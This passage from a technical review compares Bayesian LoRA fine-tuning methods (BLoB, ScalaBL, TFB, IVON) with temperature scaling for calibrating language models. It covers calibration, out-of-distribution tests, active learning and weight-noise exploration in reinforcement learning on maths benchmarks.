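TFB did worse than in its developers' tests, partly because it started from ordinary adapters, which also left it behind BLoB on Llama 3.1. Overfitting may have contributed too. The small Winogrande dataset has 640 examples, so 5,000 steps amount to 31 passes through it, while Shi and colleagues made five. After so many passes, the training loss can be close to zero. If it is 0.001, a tolerance of 0.3% lets it rise by only 0.000003, so TFB can add very little noise.

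Learned variances failed on the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights. Trained with BLoB on the small dataset, it answered 50.1% of the Winogrande questions correctly, no better than guessing between two options. Its ECE was 0.016 and its NLL 0.694, almost exactly the NLL it would get by always giving each option a probability of 0.5. With ordinary LoRA it got 57.4% right but had an ECE of 0.401 and an NLL of 3.98, so guessing scores better on both metrics than a model that had learned something. With 4 billion weights or more, BLoB was at least as accurate as ordinary LoRA on this dataset.

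### Results with more training data

Winogrande comes in several sizes, which Samplawski and colleagues used to vary the amount of training data. The table gives the test NLL of the 8-billion-weight model.

| Training examples | Passes through the data | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 2.06 |
| 640 | 31 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.87 |
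| 2,558 | 8 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The methods' results converge as the dataset grows, which is expected if enough data removes epistemic uncertainty. But every run had the same number of steps, so training made about 60 times as many passes over the smallest dataset as over the largest. Ordinary LoRA might have needed much less correction on small datasets if training had stopped earlier.

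Temperature scaling had 30,164 labelled validation examples here, an advantage that would be rare in practice. It may still have done worse than it could, because the validation examples come only from the largest version of Winogrande and probably differ from the test questions. With 10,234 training examples, it raised the NLL of the smallest model from 0.70 to 0.75, although T = 1 would have left it unchanged.

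### Unfamiliar inputs

A single temperature T can correct the average confidence on familiar data, which is most of what ECE measures there. Weight noise can do the same, so the two approaches can match on ECE for that data. Temperature scaling applies the same correction to unfamiliar inputs, so a familiar and an unfamiliar input with equal scores still get equal probabilities. Weight noise can reduce confidence more on the unfamiliar input if the noise changes that input's scores more.

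The three designs differ in this respect. For a layer input x, the noise in the kth direction of the adapter has these standard deviations, where σ_k belongs to ScalaBL's kth scale factor and BLoB's value is before multiplication by B:

BLoB: √(Σ_j Ω_kj² x_j²)

ScalaBL: σ_k × |(Ax)_k|

TFB: σ_q × ‖x‖

Suppose a rank-1 adapter has two input features, and the training data nearly always involve the first. The entries of A are 1 and 0.1, and B has length 1. BLoB has learned standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1, and the other two methods use a noise level of 0.05.

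| Input | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second feature only | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

BLoB can be more uncertain about the rare feature than about the common one. ScalaBL is less uncertain about the rare feature because its noise is proportional to the adapter's own output, and TFB gives both the same uncertainty. In a full model, later layers can amplify the noise by different amounts, so any of the designs could still be more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. Experiments are needed to test whether they are.

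In one such experiment, Samplawski and colleagues trained adapters on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions and tested them on harder questions in biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The table shows the NLL averaged over the five subjects.

| Model size | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.72 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
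| 1.7 billion | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 4 billion | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 8 billion | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 14 billion | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Weight noise does not show the expected advantage. Temperature scaling matches BLoB on the two smallest models and clearly beats it on the others. At 8 billion weights, temperature scaling has the lower NLL in four of the five subjects. ScalaBL also does better than BLoB on the larger models, even though BLoB can vary its noise with the input far more flexibly. Samplawski and colleagues regard this as a poor test because the results depend heavily on the model's knowledge from before fine-tuning.

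Their other test keeps the reasoning the same but changes how the problem is presented. They trained adapters to evaluate logical formulas, then tested them on the same kind of problem drawn as a circuit. For the model with 4 billion weights, temperature scaling worsened the NLL on circuits from 0.77 to 0.85, presumably because it had increased the model's confidence, which helped slightly on formulas. BLoB scored 0.68, ScalaBL 0.67 and TFB 0.65.

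TFB used ordinary adapters, so its gain over ordinary LoRA is good evidence that noise can help where output scaling does harm. But the gain is less useful than it looks, because ordinary LoRA got 61.3% right in every run, which suggests that it gave the same answer to nearly every question. If 61.3% is the share of the more common answer, always predicting that answer with probability 0.613 would give an NLL of 0.67, almost as good as TFB's. TFB also raised the NLL on familiar formulas from 0.29 to 0.41, far beyond its tolerance. A five-round search never tries a σ_q below 0.007, so it can end with too much noise. With 8 billion weights, BLoB had the clearest advantage on circuits, with 74.0% accuracy and an NLL of 0.58, compared with 64.5% and 0.62 for ordinary LoRA.

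Samplawski and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to medical images. At the highest noise level, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB were much less confident in their wrong answers than ordinary LoRA was. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

### Choosing examples to label

Weight noise reveals epistemic uncertainty through disagreement between sampled networks, which output scaling cannot do. A common measure of this disagreement, BALD, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every sampled network gives a picture a 0.5 chance of showing a cat, BALD is zero. If half the networks give a second picture a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0, BALD is 0.69, the maximum for two classes. A temperature-scaled network makes only one prediction per picture, so its BALD is zero for both.

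Samplawski and colleagues tested this in active learning on the curve task. Each method started with ten labelled examples. In every round it trained a new adapter, scored 1,000 unlabelled examples and received labels for the ten highest-scoring. The Bayesian methods scored examples with BALD, while ordinary and temperature-scaled LoRA used the entropy of their predictions. All the Bayesian methods except the Laplace approximation had a better NLL than ordinary LoRA. ScalaBL did especially well and TFB did well, but BLoB only roughly matched test-time dropout.

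This is the most favourable result for weight noise in the benchmark, and it does not favour a variance per entry. But each method chose the examples and trained on them, so a better NLL could come from choosing better examples or from being less overconfident after training on few. Samplawski and colleagues suggest the second explanation for ScalaBL, whose small number of random factors may act as useful regularisation.

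The three designs take about the same time to make a prediction because each runs the whole model ten times. They do these runs one after another, so peak memory is about the same as for ordinary LoRA. Temperature scaling needs only one run. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that it is the simpler choice if calibration is the main aim and validation data are available, and that Bayesian methods help most where the model knows little and training data are scarce.

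### IVON and exploration in reinforcement learning

IVON also gives each adapter entry its own variance, but computes it from curvature, while BLoB learns it by gradient steps. Cong and colleagues applied IVON to LoRA in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025). As in other uses of IVON, the data weight λ controls the overall noise and needs tuning.

Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, use λ to control how widely a model explores during reinforcement learning. They add noise to all the model's weights instead of to an adapter. The model writes 16 answers to each maths problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. The standard algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 answers are wrong or all are right.

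More varied answers make this less likely. Raising the temperature of the model's output makes unlikely words more probable but never changes their order. Weight noise can change the order, so a sampled model may pursue an approach that the original would hardly ever try. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested three versions:

- B3PO draws one set of weights per training step and uses it for all 16 answers.
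- M3PO draws four sets and compares the four answers from each set only with one another.
- C3PO draws four sets and compares all 16 answers together.

The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion weights. GRPO without weight noise scored 43.0%. The starting standard deviation follows from IVON's formula with h₀ = 0.001.

| λ | Starting σ | B3PO | M3PO | C3PO |
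|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.0032 | 41.9% | 42.9% | 0% (collapsed) |
| 10⁹ | 0.0010 | 42.7% | 43.2% | 44.0% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.0003 | 42.2% | 43.6% | 41.4% |

The standard errors are about half a point, so most of these differences are small, but C3PO still beat GRPO by an average of 0.9 points across three training runs of each. With Qwen2.5-Math, C3PO scored 46.9% at λ = 10¹⁰, compared with 45.4% for GRPO. On a programming benchmark with Olmo 3, it scored 15.2%, compared with 13.8% for GRPO. A baseline that raised the output temperature scored 41.5% with Olmo 3 and 45.8% with Qwen2.5-Math. C3PO needed almost the same computation as GRPO but took about 1.5 times as long, because current software switches inefficiently between sampled models.

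Venkatkrishna and colleagues also ran C3PO with one global noise level of matched size instead of IVON's separate variances. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 42.1%, below GRPO. Taken at face value, this is the strongest result for separate variances in a large model, because both versions had noise throughout training.

IVON's settings make that reading doubtful. With β₂ = 0.9999 and 559 training steps, about 95% of the initial h₀ remains in every weight's curvature estimate at the end. Unless the individual estimates were extreme, the per-weight variances must have stayed nearly equal. An earlier, separate stage of fine-tuning with IVON also left fewer than 8% of the curvature values more than 10% away from h₀, and starting from those values instead of a constant made no clear difference. The 1.9-point gap may therefore come from another difference between the two versions, or from chance, since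 the version with one noise level was run only once.
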